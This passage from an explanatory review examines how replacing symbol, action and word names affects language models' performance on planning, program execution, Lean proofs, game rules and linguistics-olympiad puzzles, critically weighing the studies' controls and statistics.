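| 50% | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| 75% | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| 100% | 16 of 40 (40.0%) |

The size of the drop is uncertain because there are only 40 problems. The 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 80% for problems with the original names and from 26% to 55% for fully renamed problems. The small rise at the end is probably noise.

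Using the same 40 problems at every level is a strength of the design. In another part of the study, Debnath and colleagues tested the same model on two separately generated sets, and it solved 30% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 35% of the Mystery ones. Someone who saw only those figures would conclude that renaming did no harm, but the two sets may have differed in difficulty.

The conditions of the test probably explain much of the contrast with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen2.5-72B is not a reasoning model, and its answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, while Gemini could use up to 65,536. The prompt told Qwen to think step by step but also to output only the final plan, and the checking program rejected any answer containing a line that was not an action. Qwen therefore had almost no opportunity to work through the unfamiliar names in writing. A model that has to plan without writing out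 its reasoning may depend more on names that indicate what each action does.

Training a model to reason isn't enough to prevent the drop, though. Qwen lost 11 of its 27 solved problems, or 41%, the same proportion that DeepSeek-R1 lost on Corrêa and colleagues' harder tasks.

Qwen never declined to answer. Its additional failures came from actions that were malformed or not permitted at that point in the plan. The checker also rejected any action name that did not belong to the renamed version, so a correct plan in the old vocabulary would have failed. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky (2024) trained a language model to plan and then tested it on disguised Blocksworld, which was not in its training data. The model scored 0% and tended to write the original Blocksworld actions instead of the renamed ones. Translating such answers into the new names and rescoring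 them would show whether a model had failed to plan or only failed to use those names.

Misleading names can reduce planning success more than meaningless ones. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) cut success by more than 70% with names optimised to mislead.

### New symbols and swapped meanings in programs

Programming languages allow a direct comparison between renaming symbols and changing the rules. A tester can replace "+" with a symbol the model has rarely seen, or keep "+" and say that it now means subtraction. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does both with a small version of the language C. Here is how one line of a program changes, with ◇ and ◆ standing in for the paper's letters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script.

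| Version | Line of the program | Rule in the prompt | Value of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual meanings | x = 7 + 2 | + adds | 9 |
| New symbols | x ◇ 7 ◆ 2 | ◇ assigns a value, ◆ adds | 9 |
| Swapped meanings | x = 7 + 2 | + subtracts | 5 |

The version with new symbols is a symbol remapping, and the version with swapped meanings is a counterfactual variant. The swap also exchanged multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", and "and" with "or". In all three versions, the prompt contained the language's complete formal rules, and the model had to predict the final value of every variable. The variable names were already random strings, so they gave no hints about what a program was for.

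The study covered eleven models from 2024 and 2025. These are some of the scores on 162 short programs.

| | Usual meanings | New symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| QwQ-32B | 98% | 86% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32-billion-weight Qwen version) | 95% | 77% | 3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, told to reason step by step | 77% | 48% | 2% |
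| GPT-4o-mini, told to reason step by step | 65% | 27% | 3% |

New symbols barely affected the three strongest models. Swapped meanings hurt every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro far more than new symbols did, which suggests that the usual meanings interfered. Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's score with the usual meanings from 25% to 77%, but its score with swapped meanings fell from 5% to 2%. Apparently, Llama got better at running the programs but still treated "+" as addition.

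The swap may also have changed how hard the programs were. A loop that used to repeat while i was less than n now repeats while i is greater than n, so it might stop immediately or run longer. But that can hardly explain scores of 2% or 3%, when Gemini got 98% of the same programs right.

Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested comprehension by asking models to match formal rules to plain-English descriptions, with five options each time. Most models scored close to 100% in all three versions, so they could read the notation. But the test covered one rule at a time, so it doesn't show that they could follow an unusual rule through a whole program.

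The notation used to state the rules in the prompt made a large difference. The scores in the table come from a notation that breaks each calculation into very small steps. The rules were also written in a notation called K, which uses fewer, larger steps. QwQ-32B scored 98% in both notations when the symbols had their usual meanings. With swapped meanings, it scored 7% in the first notation and 71% in K. The 7% is therefore a poor measure of whether the model can follow a rule that contradicts a symbol's usual meaning.

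Formal rules could lower accuracy even when they added no new information. Qwen2.5-32B, answering without written reasoning, predicted 50% of the programs correctly with no rules in the prompt and 33% when the prompt included the usual rules. Thimmaiah and colleagues used the score with the usual rules as the baseline for measuring the effect of new or swapped symbols, so they did not attribute this drop to the symbols.

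### Whether token splitting explains the drop

Rare letters often take several tokens each, so the new symbols made the prompts longer as well as less familiar. To separate these effects, Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced the Caucasian Albanian letters with symbols that GPT-4o-mini's tokenizer treats as single tokens. If splitting letters into several tokens had caused the low scores, this change should have raised them.

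| GPT-4o-mini | Rare letters | One-token symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Small-step rules, direct answer | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Small-step rules, step by step | 21.8% | 19.3% |
| K rules, direct answer | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| K rules, step by step | 18.1% | 16.9% |

The scores fell slightly instead of rising. GPT-4o-mini had scored 65% or more with the usual symbols when it reasoned step by step, so it had plenty of room to improve. This is good evidence that splitting was not the main problem for this model on short programs. However, GPT-4o-mini's score with K rules and rare letters was 38% in the study's main results but 18.1% in this control, so something else may have differed between the runs.

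The control leaves the question open for other models and for longer programs. On a set of artificial programs with a median length of 794 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69% to 47% with the new symbols, and GPT-5-mini fell from 55% to 23%. The rare letters roughly doubled the programs' median token count, from about 9,200 to about 19,000. Both models had handled the new symbols almost perfectly in short programs, so the extra length plausibly caused at least part of this drop. Repeating the one-token control on the long programs would test this.

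In another of the study's tasks, models had to write out every step of a program's execution, including the rule applied and the value of each variable, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 32% when the symbols had their usual meanings and 35% for each of the two altered versions. Neither change lowered its score, so its failures must have come instead from the length of the task and the strict marking.

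The study's title describes most of the eleven models well, at least when familiar symbols had new meanings. It doesn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro on short programs, where that model followed the swapped rules almost perfectly. Newer models have appeared since.

### Proofs with renamed mathematics

Mathematical proofs offer a similar test, because a computer can check them too if they are written in a language such as Lean. The Natural Number Game is a set of Lean exercises that begins with a few axioms about the counting numbers and builds up addition, multiplication and ordering from them. Each proof may use only what came before. The theorem names help, since "add_comm" is obviously about changing the order of a sum, and someone who has seen the usual proof may remember it.

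Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, scrambled the names of all the definitions, operators, axioms and theorems in 68 of these problems. The amount of scrambling depended on a noise level λ, which went from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The chance of replacing any particular character was

P = λ^2.5,

so it was under 2% at the lowest level above zero, where most names were still readable, and 100% at the highest. The procedure also inserted and deleted some characters. Five models attempted every problem five times at each level, and Lean checked the proofs.

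Li compared the scores across the six levels with an analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages differ by more than the variation between runs would explain. The differences were statistically significant for GPT-4o (p = 0.024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.0001), which Li classes as general-purpose models. They were not significant for GPT-5 (p = 0.086), DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.157) or DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (p = 0.308), which are classed as reasoning models or built on one. Li concludes that reasoning models keep the same accuracy without meaningful names.

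That goes further than the test justifies. A nonsignificant result may mean that renaming had no effect, or that five runs were too few to detect one, and GPT-5's result was fairly close to the usual threshold of 0.05. In Corrêa and colleagues' planning test, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 26% and 41% fewer tasks after renaming, so neither model is generally immune to it. The proofs may have been short enough for both models to keep track of the new names.

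The test also looks for any difference between the levels, not just a steady decline. Li noticed that partly scrambled names sometimes did more harm than fully scrambled ones, and suggests that the parts of a familiar name that are left can mislead a model.

All five models took significantly longer to answer when the names were scrambled. Li calls this a "latency tax" and suspects that the models had to search harder or reconstruct the logic for themselves. Unusual characters also take more tokens to read and write, which would slow a model even if it reasoned in the same way.

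Li reports that no model translated the scrambled terms back or mentioned the standard axioms of arithmetic. This is somewhat surprising, because Gemini often recognised planning domains, and the counting numbers are among the most familiar structures in mathematics. But OpenAI does not show users GPT-5's full reasoning, so GPT-5 could have recognised the axioms without mentioning them in its answer. Li suggests that a more rigorous test would use entirely new axioms, so that a model would have no known theory to recognise.

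## How the choice of replacement names affects the model

A renaming test works best if the new names give the model no information and are easy for it to process. These two aims often conflict, and the choice of names can change a score as much as the choice of model can.

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) compared three kinds of replacement name in 35 games, including chess, Othello and Connect Four. Each model received a game's rules in a formal logic language and a sequence of five moves, then had to list every fact that was true of the resulting position.

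| Original name | Placeholder | Dictionary words | Random string |
|---|---|---|---|
| cell | term12 | openvessel | AoinIj6 |
| opponent | term14 | calmcompass | Uivv5E |

The scores below give the share of positions that each model got exactly right.

| | Original names | Random strings | Placeholders | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
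| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Every model scored worst with dictionary words, and all but Llama scored significantly worse with them than with random strings. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that the words' real meanings conflicted with the rules. The effect varied greatly between games. In one version of Othello, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75% with the original names, 65% with either random strings or placeholders, and 5% with dictionary words. In Connect Four, it scored at least 90% with all four kinds of names. Conflicting meanings may not be the only cause, because compounds like "openvessel" are also longer than the random strings. The researchers also used one list of replacements for all the games, so a few especially confusing words could have lowered many scores.

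They also conclude that random strings are easier than placeholders, perhaps because placeholders such as "term12" and "term14" look alike. The evidence for this is weaker, because the difference in exact scores was not significant for any model, and two of the four did slightly better with placeholders. All four did better with random strings on a more lenient measure, the Jaccard index, which divides the number of facts that the two lists share by the number that appear in either. A model that lists nine of ten correct facts and one false one gets 9/11, or 0.82. On this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better with random strings (0.90) than with the original names (0.87).

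Llama scored too low overall for its results to show much about the effect of names (a floor effect). Almost all of its 5.9% came from two versions of a large tic-tac-toe game, which it got right every time.

Renaming also lowered scores more when the model had to keep track of more. Replacing the original names with placeholders lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8.9 points after one move and by 18.1 points after ten.

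The original names are not neutral either. An apparent mistake in the written rules of a farming game makes players lose their other goods whenever they buy or grow something. The Gemini models let players keep the goods, as common sense would suggest. Familiar words may have encouraged the models to make this error, but replacing them with random strings only raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 30% to 35%.

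### Names that suggest a story

*Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) needed names without associations for a game about discovering tools. The player has to open every door in a vault within a limited number of actions. Searching a door turns up a random key and a shard, and combining the right two kinds of shard builds a machine that supplies the key to any door. The model types one short command per turn and must copy object names exactly.

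The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 40 games with three kinds of name.

| Names | Example | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Single letters | k | 26 of 40 |
| Pronounceable nonsense | mifkand | 24 of 40 |
| Random strings | 5GOSZE6r | 0 of 40 |

The nonsense words sounded like names from a fantasy novel, and the model made up a story to match. In one game, it invented a hint about fusing three objects into a "masterglyph", then a "rune-sphere" that reset the vault and a "wardbane" to destroy it. It also wrote its own victory messages. The scores don't show this, since a difference of two games in 40 could easily be luck. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues discovered it by reading the transcripts, and chose single letters for their main experiments.

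The paper reports that when the replacement names were random strings, the model forgot what it was holding and tried to use objects that did not exist. The complete failure is surprising because the standard game has only five to seven different names, and the model could reread them in the transcript. The paper doesn't count the copying mistakes. Correct commands could also have failed because of a fault in the program that read them, such as handling capital letters inconsistently. The game logs are public, so someone could check.

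### Twenty disguises for one puzzle

*Mystery Blocksworld* uses one set of replacement names, in which picking up a block becomes "attack". *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* adds 14 more sets and tests QwQ-32B on the same 300 four-block puzzles with each of the 15. It later tries another five. Some of the results are below.

| Names for pick up, put down, stack and unstack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
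| The ordinary words | 96% |
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |

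Even without the random strings, accuracy ranged from 5% to 48% on puzzles with identical solutions. A tester who chose the gardening words would have concluded that QwQ could hardly solve disguised planning puzzles, while one who chose "whisper" and "banish" would have thought it much more capable.

The researchers think that words with related meanings are the hardest to reinterpret, because together they suggest a different activity with its own rules. The results for the gardening and legal vocabularies fit this explanation. So do those for the vocabulary in which "release" means pick up and "grasp" means put down, almost the reverse of their usual meanings. But the cooking words are just as closely related, and QwQ did about as well with them as with nonsense words. If conflicting meanings were the only obstacle, nonsense words should also have produced better results than "illuminate"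 and "silence", but they did not. Each kind of vocabulary had only one or two examples, and the names for facts changed along with the names for actions, so it is hard to say which words caused the trouble.

QwQ scored higher with random strings than with any other disguise because it recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the strings back into the usual actions, so it did little reasoning in unfamiliar terms. It used only about 2,000 reasoning tokens, far fewer than with other names. The researchers suspect that QwQ's training data included some disguised version of the puzzle. Alternatively, the familiar structure may have been easier to see because the strings had no meaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Blocksworld from its structure in a similar way. Testing QwQ on newly generated strings would help to separate these explanations.

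### Why random strings helped in one test and hurt in another

Random strings were among the better replacements in the 35 games and the best disguise for QwQ, but they were useless in the vault. The tasks made different demands on the model. In the games, it saw the full rules and answered once, so it mainly had to tell the names apart, which is easy with distinct strings. QwQ could mostly stop using the strings once it had translated them. In the vault, the model had to copy the strings correctly turn after turn, with little room to reason between commands.

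The effect of the replacement names also depends on the model. OpenAI's o1-preview did worse with random strings than with the "attack" vocabulary, while QwQ did better with random strings. OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning, so readers can't tell from the scores whether it recognised the puzzle in either form.

A drop in performance after renaming therefore measures the effect of particular names on a particular task. Single letters worked well in the vault, but there are only 26 of them, and many formal problems need more names.

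### Measuring what a renamed action means to the model

When a model fails with "attack" and "feast", we can't tell from its score whether it never worked out what the words meant or worked them out and then planned badly. Researchers who can see inside the model can also look for evidence in its computation. A model computes in successive stages called *layers*, and at each layer it has a long list of numbers for every token. This list is the token's *representation*, and it changes with the surrounding text.

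*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* compares these lists across vocabularies. At a given point in QwQ's reasoning, the researchers collected the recent mentions of an action word, such as "attack", and averaged their representations. They then subtracted the average for all four actions in that vocabulary, which removes what the four have in common. Finally, they averaged the results for the same action across vocabularies.

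A made-up example with two numbers instead of thousands shows why this might isolate the meaning of an action. Suppose the first number reflects a word's ordinary meaning and the second reflects its role in the puzzle.

| | Pick up | Put down |
|---|---|---|
| First vocabulary | attack (7, 1) | succumb (5, −1) |
| After subtracting their average, (6, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Second vocabulary | illuminate (2, 1) | silence (4, −1) |
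| After subtracting their average, (3, 0) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Average across vocabularies | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

Averaging over many vocabularies should cancel out most of the names' ordinary meanings and leave mainly their roles, even though real representations do not separate the two neatly.

As QwQ reasoned, its representations of the same action under different names, such as "attack" and "illuminate", became more alike. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, roughly when the model moved from examining single actions to building sequences of them. The representations also became more similar to those of the original actions in ordinary Blocksworld.

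The researchers also note that different actions became less alike, and take this as a sign that the model was actively distinguishing them. Some of that change follows from the arithmetic, because the four actions in a vocabulary add up to zero after the subtraction. If one moves towards a shared average, the others must on balance move away from it.

### Inserting the representations into a new attempt

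Similarity alone does not show that a representation helps the model solve anything. To test this, the researchers took representations from late in QwQ's reasoning on 40 puzzles it had solved and inserted them early in its reasoning on 100 others. Wherever an action or fact name appeared between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, they replaced its representation h with

h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v,

where v is the later representation, and then rescaled h′ to the original length of h. The model continued from there. The table shows the average change in accuracy over 14 vocabularies, leaving out the random strings.

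| Layer | v from the same vocabulary | v averaged across vocabularies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.6 points (p = 0.042) | +1.8 points (p = 0.044) |
| 30 | +0.6 points (p = 0.313) | +1.4 points (p = 0.139) |
| 40 | +0.6 points (p = 0.274) | +1.4 points (p = 0.021) |
| 50 | +0.4 points (p = 0.365) | +0.9 points (p = 0.075) |

All eight changes are positive but small. Three are statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but none would be at the threshold of about 0.006 that a standard correction for eight tests requires. Accuracy with the "attack" vocabulary rose by up to 11 points, but that figure comes from the layer, out of four, that worked best for that vocabulary. The average across vocabularies included the one being tested, so the experiment does not fully show that a role learned from some names transfers to others.

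The controls make these results harder to interpret. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy by 0.4 points at layer 20, which suggests that the content of v mattered there. But in the early layers noise improved accuracy, perhaps because it weakened the misleading ordinary meanings. The researchers also shuffled the representations, for example giving "pick up" the one for "stack". This lowered accuracy in the middle layers, as expected if the model uses the roles, but from layer 30 onwards it helped about as much as inserting the correct representations. This result is tentative because they tested shuffling on fewer vocabularies and layers, but it casts doubt on the gain at layer 40.

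Two further tests compared correct and shuffled representations. In one, the researchers replaced the representations of action and fact words with averages from across vocabularies, and QwQ did better when each word received the right average than when the averages were shuffled. In the other, they subtracted the converged representations from the model's own, which lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones did. But QwQ kept reasonable accuracy even when every action received the same representation, so it must have been able to get much of the information it needed from elsewhere, such as its own written notes about what each action did.

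A much simpler task gives clearer evidence that a model can separate roles from words. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B sequences of arbitrary tokens with the pattern ABA or ABB. After two examples, the model completed a third correctly 95% of the time. People seem to carry the same sorts of repetition pattern over to new letters in artificial-grammar experiments.

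To find out how the model did this, Yang and colleagues ran it on pairs of prompts like these, with each prompt shortened here to one example.

| Pattern | Example | To complete | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | cup hat cup | pen fox | pen |
| ABB | hat cup cup | fox pen | pen |

Both examples end in "cup", but "cup" repeats the example's first word in ABA and its second word in ABB. The researchers copied the model's internal activity at that final word from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. This pushed the model towards answering "fox", the correct answer if "pen fox" followed the ABB pattern. Since the word was the same in both prompts, the copied activity must have included information about its role. In a control, they kept the pattern the same and swapped the words in the last, incomplete example. This affected a different set of components.

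From these tests, Yang and colleagues infer three steps. Early components convert words into roles, such as A and B. Later ones predict which role comes next, and the last ones look up the word that currently fills it. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch on such a task also develop the components for the first step. This is good evidence that models abstract from particular words, but the roles depend only on which words match. The actions in a planning problem have preconditions and effects, which are harder to represent.

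### Representations that a model does not use

A model can also represent a structure without being able to use it. When the researchers gave QwQ's written reasoning to Qwen2.5-32B, the base model from which Alibaba trained QwQ, the base model's representations converged in much the same way, but slightly more slowly. Yet on its own, Qwen2.5-32B scored 0% with the "attack" vocabulary. The researchers conclude that language models generally adapt in this way, and that reasoning models benefit because they write enough text for it to happen. However, the base model was reading QwQ's explanations of the actions, so its representations may partly reflect conclusions that QwQ had already stated.

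The method behind these comparisons comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*. They arranged unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a grid that the model never saw, then gave Llama 3.1 8B a long sequence in which each word was a grid neighbour of the one before. After enough words, the model's representations formed a recognisable grid, and the model became good at naming a valid next word. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a scrambled circle, the usual order remained the strongest pattern in the representations, and the new order appeared as a weaker one. The model still learned to follow the new order, which suggests that a word's old meaning can persist without preventing a model from using a new one.

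Park and colleagues took the grid as a sign that the model had inferred the structure and was using it to choose valid words. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. The model can succeed by finding where the current word, such as "apple", appeared earlier and predicting one of the words that followed it. Some of its components, called previous-token heads, also mix each word's representation with that of the word before it. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours, so this mixing makes neighbours' representations more similar. A grid appears even without a language model if you take 16 random lists of numbers and add to each the average of its neighbours' lists.

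Switching off attention heads in the same Llama model supports this account. Without the 32 heads most involved in recalling what came next, accuracy fell from about 90% to 40%, but the grid remained. Without the top 32 previous-token heads, accuracy fell to about 30% and the grid broke up. Switching off 32 other heads at random left accuracy at about 85%. The grid is therefore not enough for good performance, and may be a by-product. The account is incomplete, since the mixing happens from the start while the grid takes many steps to appear. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two structures and found both represented at once, which they think copying alone cannot easily explain. They favour an explanation that combines copying with inference about the structure.

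The same doubt applies to QwQ. Different names for the same action tend to appear in similar sentences, so QwQ's representations of them could grow more similar partly because they take in information from the surrounding words.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models could use the grid for a new task. After a walk, the prompt gave examples that paired words according to a rule, such as matching each with the word two cells below, and asked the model to complete another pair. A model cannot do this by copying a remembered step, because the walk never jumps two cells. Four open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families represented the grid but did poorly on the task, reaching about 40% at best on a four-by-four grid. Some of them scored over 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates. They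 could evidently learn the rule from examples but had trouble applying it to a layout they had only inferred.

Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models scored close to 100% when the prompt listed the coordinates, so they too could apply the rule. Lepori and colleagues could not look inside these models to check whether they had represented the grid, so they asked the Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk. Some answers failed even with a lenient grader that accepted any mention of a grid of the right size.

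## Linguistics puzzles in altered spelling

Many puzzles in linguistics olympiads, which are contests for school students, depend on patterns within words, so replacing whole words, as Mystery Blocksworld does, would ruin them. A typical puzzle gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and contestants have to work out the rules and translate something new. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) respelled 82 of these puzzles so that language models would get little help from what they already knew about the languages. It also ran more controls than most studies of this kind.

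### A Turkish puzzle and its respelling

The Turkish words below come from *Türkış Delıt*, a puzzle from NACLO, a North American contest. The *LingOly* page in Inspect Evals, an open collection of tests for language models, shows a respelled version.

| Meaning | Turkish | Altered spelling |
|---|---|---|
| endless | sonsuz | pölpüb |
| cashless | parasız | semepib |
| nameless | isimsiz | ıpırpıb |
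| without milk | sütsüz | pıspıb |
| lacking strength | takatsiz | seçespıb |

The Turkish ending means "without", and its vowel depends on the last vowel before it.

| Last vowel before the ending | Ending | How these vowels sound |
|---|---|---|
| e or i | -siz | Tongue forward, lips spread |
| ö or ü | -süz | Tongue forward, lips rounded |
| a or ı | -sız | Tongue back, lips spread |
| o or u | -suz | Tongue back, lips rounded |

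The puzzle includes pronunciation notes, so a contestant can notice that the ending matches the vowel before it, a pattern linguists call *vowel harmony*. In one question, contestants must identify the two words that break the pattern because they contain loanwords. One is "takatsiz", which has -siz after an a.

A careless respelling would break the pattern. For example, swapping only u and ı turns "sonsuz" into "sonsız" and "parasız" into "parasuz", so the rounded o goes with the spread ı and the spread a with the rounded u. A solver could still memorise which ending follows which vowel, but the pronunciation notes would no longer help, and the exceptions would be much harder to spot.

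Khouja and colleagues therefore wrote separate rules for each puzzle. In Turkish, the four pairs of vowels can trade places, but each pair has to stay together. If the letters also keep their places within the pairs, only 4! = 24 of the 8! = 40,320 arrangements of the eight vowels are allowed, including the original one. The researchers treated combinations such as the English "sh" as single letters and kept loanwords that help people get started. In a puzzle on the language Taa, for instance, many contestants began by guessing that "bòkòsè" meant "box".

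The printed Turkish example does not quite follow the method's rule of one-for-one replacement, because both i and ü have become ı, and both p and t have become s. The altered ending therefore has only three forms (-püb, -pib and -pıb) instead of four. Every question still has a definite answer, and the puzzle may even be slightly easier. One example is not enough to tell whether other puzzles have the same fault.

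### How far the scores fell

The 82 puzzles come from the UK Linguistics Olympiad and require 1,005 separate answers. With up to six random respellings of each puzzle, the test has 6,995 items. Khouja and colleagues ran it on 15 model variants, counting different reasoning settings of one model separately.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched the official one exactly. In the language Ulwa, for example, "your iguana", said to several people, is "kahmanama". Claude Opus 4.1 answered "kahmana", which has the wrong form of "your". Partial credit would have rewarded the model mostly for copying "kahma", the word for iguana, from the puzzle.

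The best score fell from about 0.59 on the original puzzles to 0.48 on the altered ones. GPT-5 had the best score on the altered puzzles, with 0.81 on the easiest level and 0.31 on the hardest. Reasoning helped considerably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 on the altered puzzles with reasoning on and 0.30 with it off, and o3-mini scored 0.31 at high effort and 0.13 at low effort. At low effort, however, o3-mini gave no answer to 17% of the items because it ran out of tokens.

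GPT-4o's score fell by about 16 points both in an independent run by Inspect Evals (from 0.358 to 0.196) and on the benchmark's own leaderboard (from 0.314 to 0.156).

Khouja and colleagues conclude that models often rely on knowledge of a language instead of reasoning, so ordinary scores overstate how well they reason. But scores on the respelled puzzles could also have fallen because the models had memorized the original answers, because strange spellings make a puzzle harder for anyone, or because the tokenizer splits the altered words badly.

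### Knowledge of the language and memory of the puzzle

One control removed the example words and sentences that a solver needs. Nobody could then work out the answers, so any correct ones had to come from knowledge, memory or luck. GPT-4o still got 8% right in the original spelling, against 2% in the altered spelling. Without answers that are easy to guess, such as single digits, the figures were 7% and 1%. For example, GPT-4o correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without seeing any Welsh examples. For Llama 3.3 70B, the same figures were 2% and 1%.

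This is good evidence that GPT-4o can sometimes answer without solving the puzzle. But its gap was about 6 points without the examples and 16 points with them, so direct translation probably accounts for less than half of the larger gap. Knowing the language could also help a model that has the examples, perhaps by confirming a rule it has guessed, but this control cannot detect that.

To rule out remembered answers, the researchers used five puzzles from the 2025 olympiad that were not yet online.

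| | Original spelling | Altered spelling | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 25% | 20% | 5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 10% | 8% | 2 |

All four models did worse on the altered versions, although none of them could have seen the answers. Contamination therefore can't be the whole explanation, but five puzzles are too few to measure how much it contributes. The change in the paper's subtitle fits this result. The first version of *LingOly-TOO* (2025) used "Disentangling Memorisation from Reasoning", and the final version replaced "memorisation" with "knowledge".

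If knowledge of the language matters, respelling should lower scores more on puzzles about well-known languages. Scores fell by 59 points on both a Japanese puzzle and a Finnish one, and by 57 on an Italian one. Across the benchmark, the drop was larger for languages with more speakers, and this relation was statistically significant at the two hardest levels for both reasoning models and other models.

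The number of speakers is a crude measure of how much a model has learned about a language. Finnish, for example, has only a few million speakers but is well represented online. A score can also fall by 59 points only if it starts at 59% or higher, so scores that started high had more room to fall. Still, the larger drops for Japanese and Finnish are the best evidence for the researchers' explanation, because a general difficulty with strange spellings would not obviously be worse for those two languages.

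### Whether respelling makes a puzzle harder

Two members of the research team with olympiad experience checked all the puzzles. Two International Linguistics Olympiad medallists from outside the team then checked only the six fairly easy puzzles chosen for an experiment with people, and confirmed that the altered versions could still be solved by the same steps. One thought the altered versions were marginally harder because the languages looked less familiar, and the other saw no difference. Their approval doesn't show whether the more complicated respellings can also be solved by the same steps.

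That experiment was a randomised trial with 172 people, all of whom spoke only English and had a university degree. Each person had up to 45 minutes for one puzzle, in either its original or its altered spelling. The researchers had also replaced some of the words to make the solutions harder to find online.

| | Original | Altered | Points lost | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21.7% | 16.0% | 5.7 | 26% |
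| All models, main text | 45% | 37% | 8.6 | 19% |
| All models, appendix | 27.8% | 15.0% | 12.8 | 46% |

The main text gives people's loss as "5.70%", but this means 5.7 percentage points, or about a quarter of their original score. The two rows for models are supposed to describe the same six puzzles, and the paper does not explain why they differ so much. According to the main text, models lost a smaller share of their score than people did, but according to the appendix they lost a much larger share.

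The main text gives a loss of 5.8 for reasoning models alone. If this was calculated in the same way as the 8.6, it is also in points, and reasoning models lost about as many points as people did. They probably started at or above the 45% average, in which case they lost at most 13% of their score.

This weakens the main claim. The people in the trial knew almost nothing of these languages, so their lower scores suggest that unfamiliar spelling is itself a handicap. Khouja and colleagues accept that a model's drop should not be attributed to language knowledge alone. On these six puzzles, reasoning models lost no more points than people did, so there is no extra drop for language knowledge to explain.

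But the six puzzles were also poorly suited to detecting an effect of knowledge. The researchers had picked languages for which Google Translate would be no help, and models probably knew little about most of them either. The puzzles came from the two easiest levels, while 72% of the benchmark's answers belong to the two hardest. Subtracting people's 5.7 points from the 11-point fall in the best scores would not show how much of the fall was due to knowledge, because the two figures come from different puzzles and very different solvers. The headline claim seems well supported for widely used languages but doubtful for obscure ones.

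The human result is uncertain too. A regression that adjusts for the mix of puzzles estimates that the altered spelling lowered scores by 5.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12 points to zero. Only half of the participants scored above 9.2%, the score expected from random guessing. On two of the six puzzles, people scored slightly higher with the altered spelling. Those who received altered puzzles also tended to submit their answers sooner (p = 0.071), so some may have given up earlier.

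### Unfamiliar tokens

A tokenizer is trained on ordinary text, so it may split respelled words into unhelpful pieces. Khouja and colleagues tested this with Aya-23-35B, an open multilingual model, by splitting the puzzle language into single letters, either by putting dashes between the letters or by making each letter a separate token.

| | Original spelling | Altered spelling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
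| Usual tokens | 8.7% | 5.0% | 3.7 points |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0.6 points |
| One token per letter | 5.3% | 3.5% | 1.8 points |

Neither change raised the scores on altered puzzles, and the researchers take this as evidence that bad token splitting does not explain the gap. But with dashes, the gap almost disappeared because scores on the original puzzles fell. The original puzzles' advantage may therefore depend on familiar tokens, either because they are easier to process or because the model needs them to recognise words it knows.

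The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, and with scores this low a floor effect is likely. Reading letter by letter is also unusual for a model. Both changes produced about nine times as many unusable answers as the usual tokens, though still under 3% of the total.

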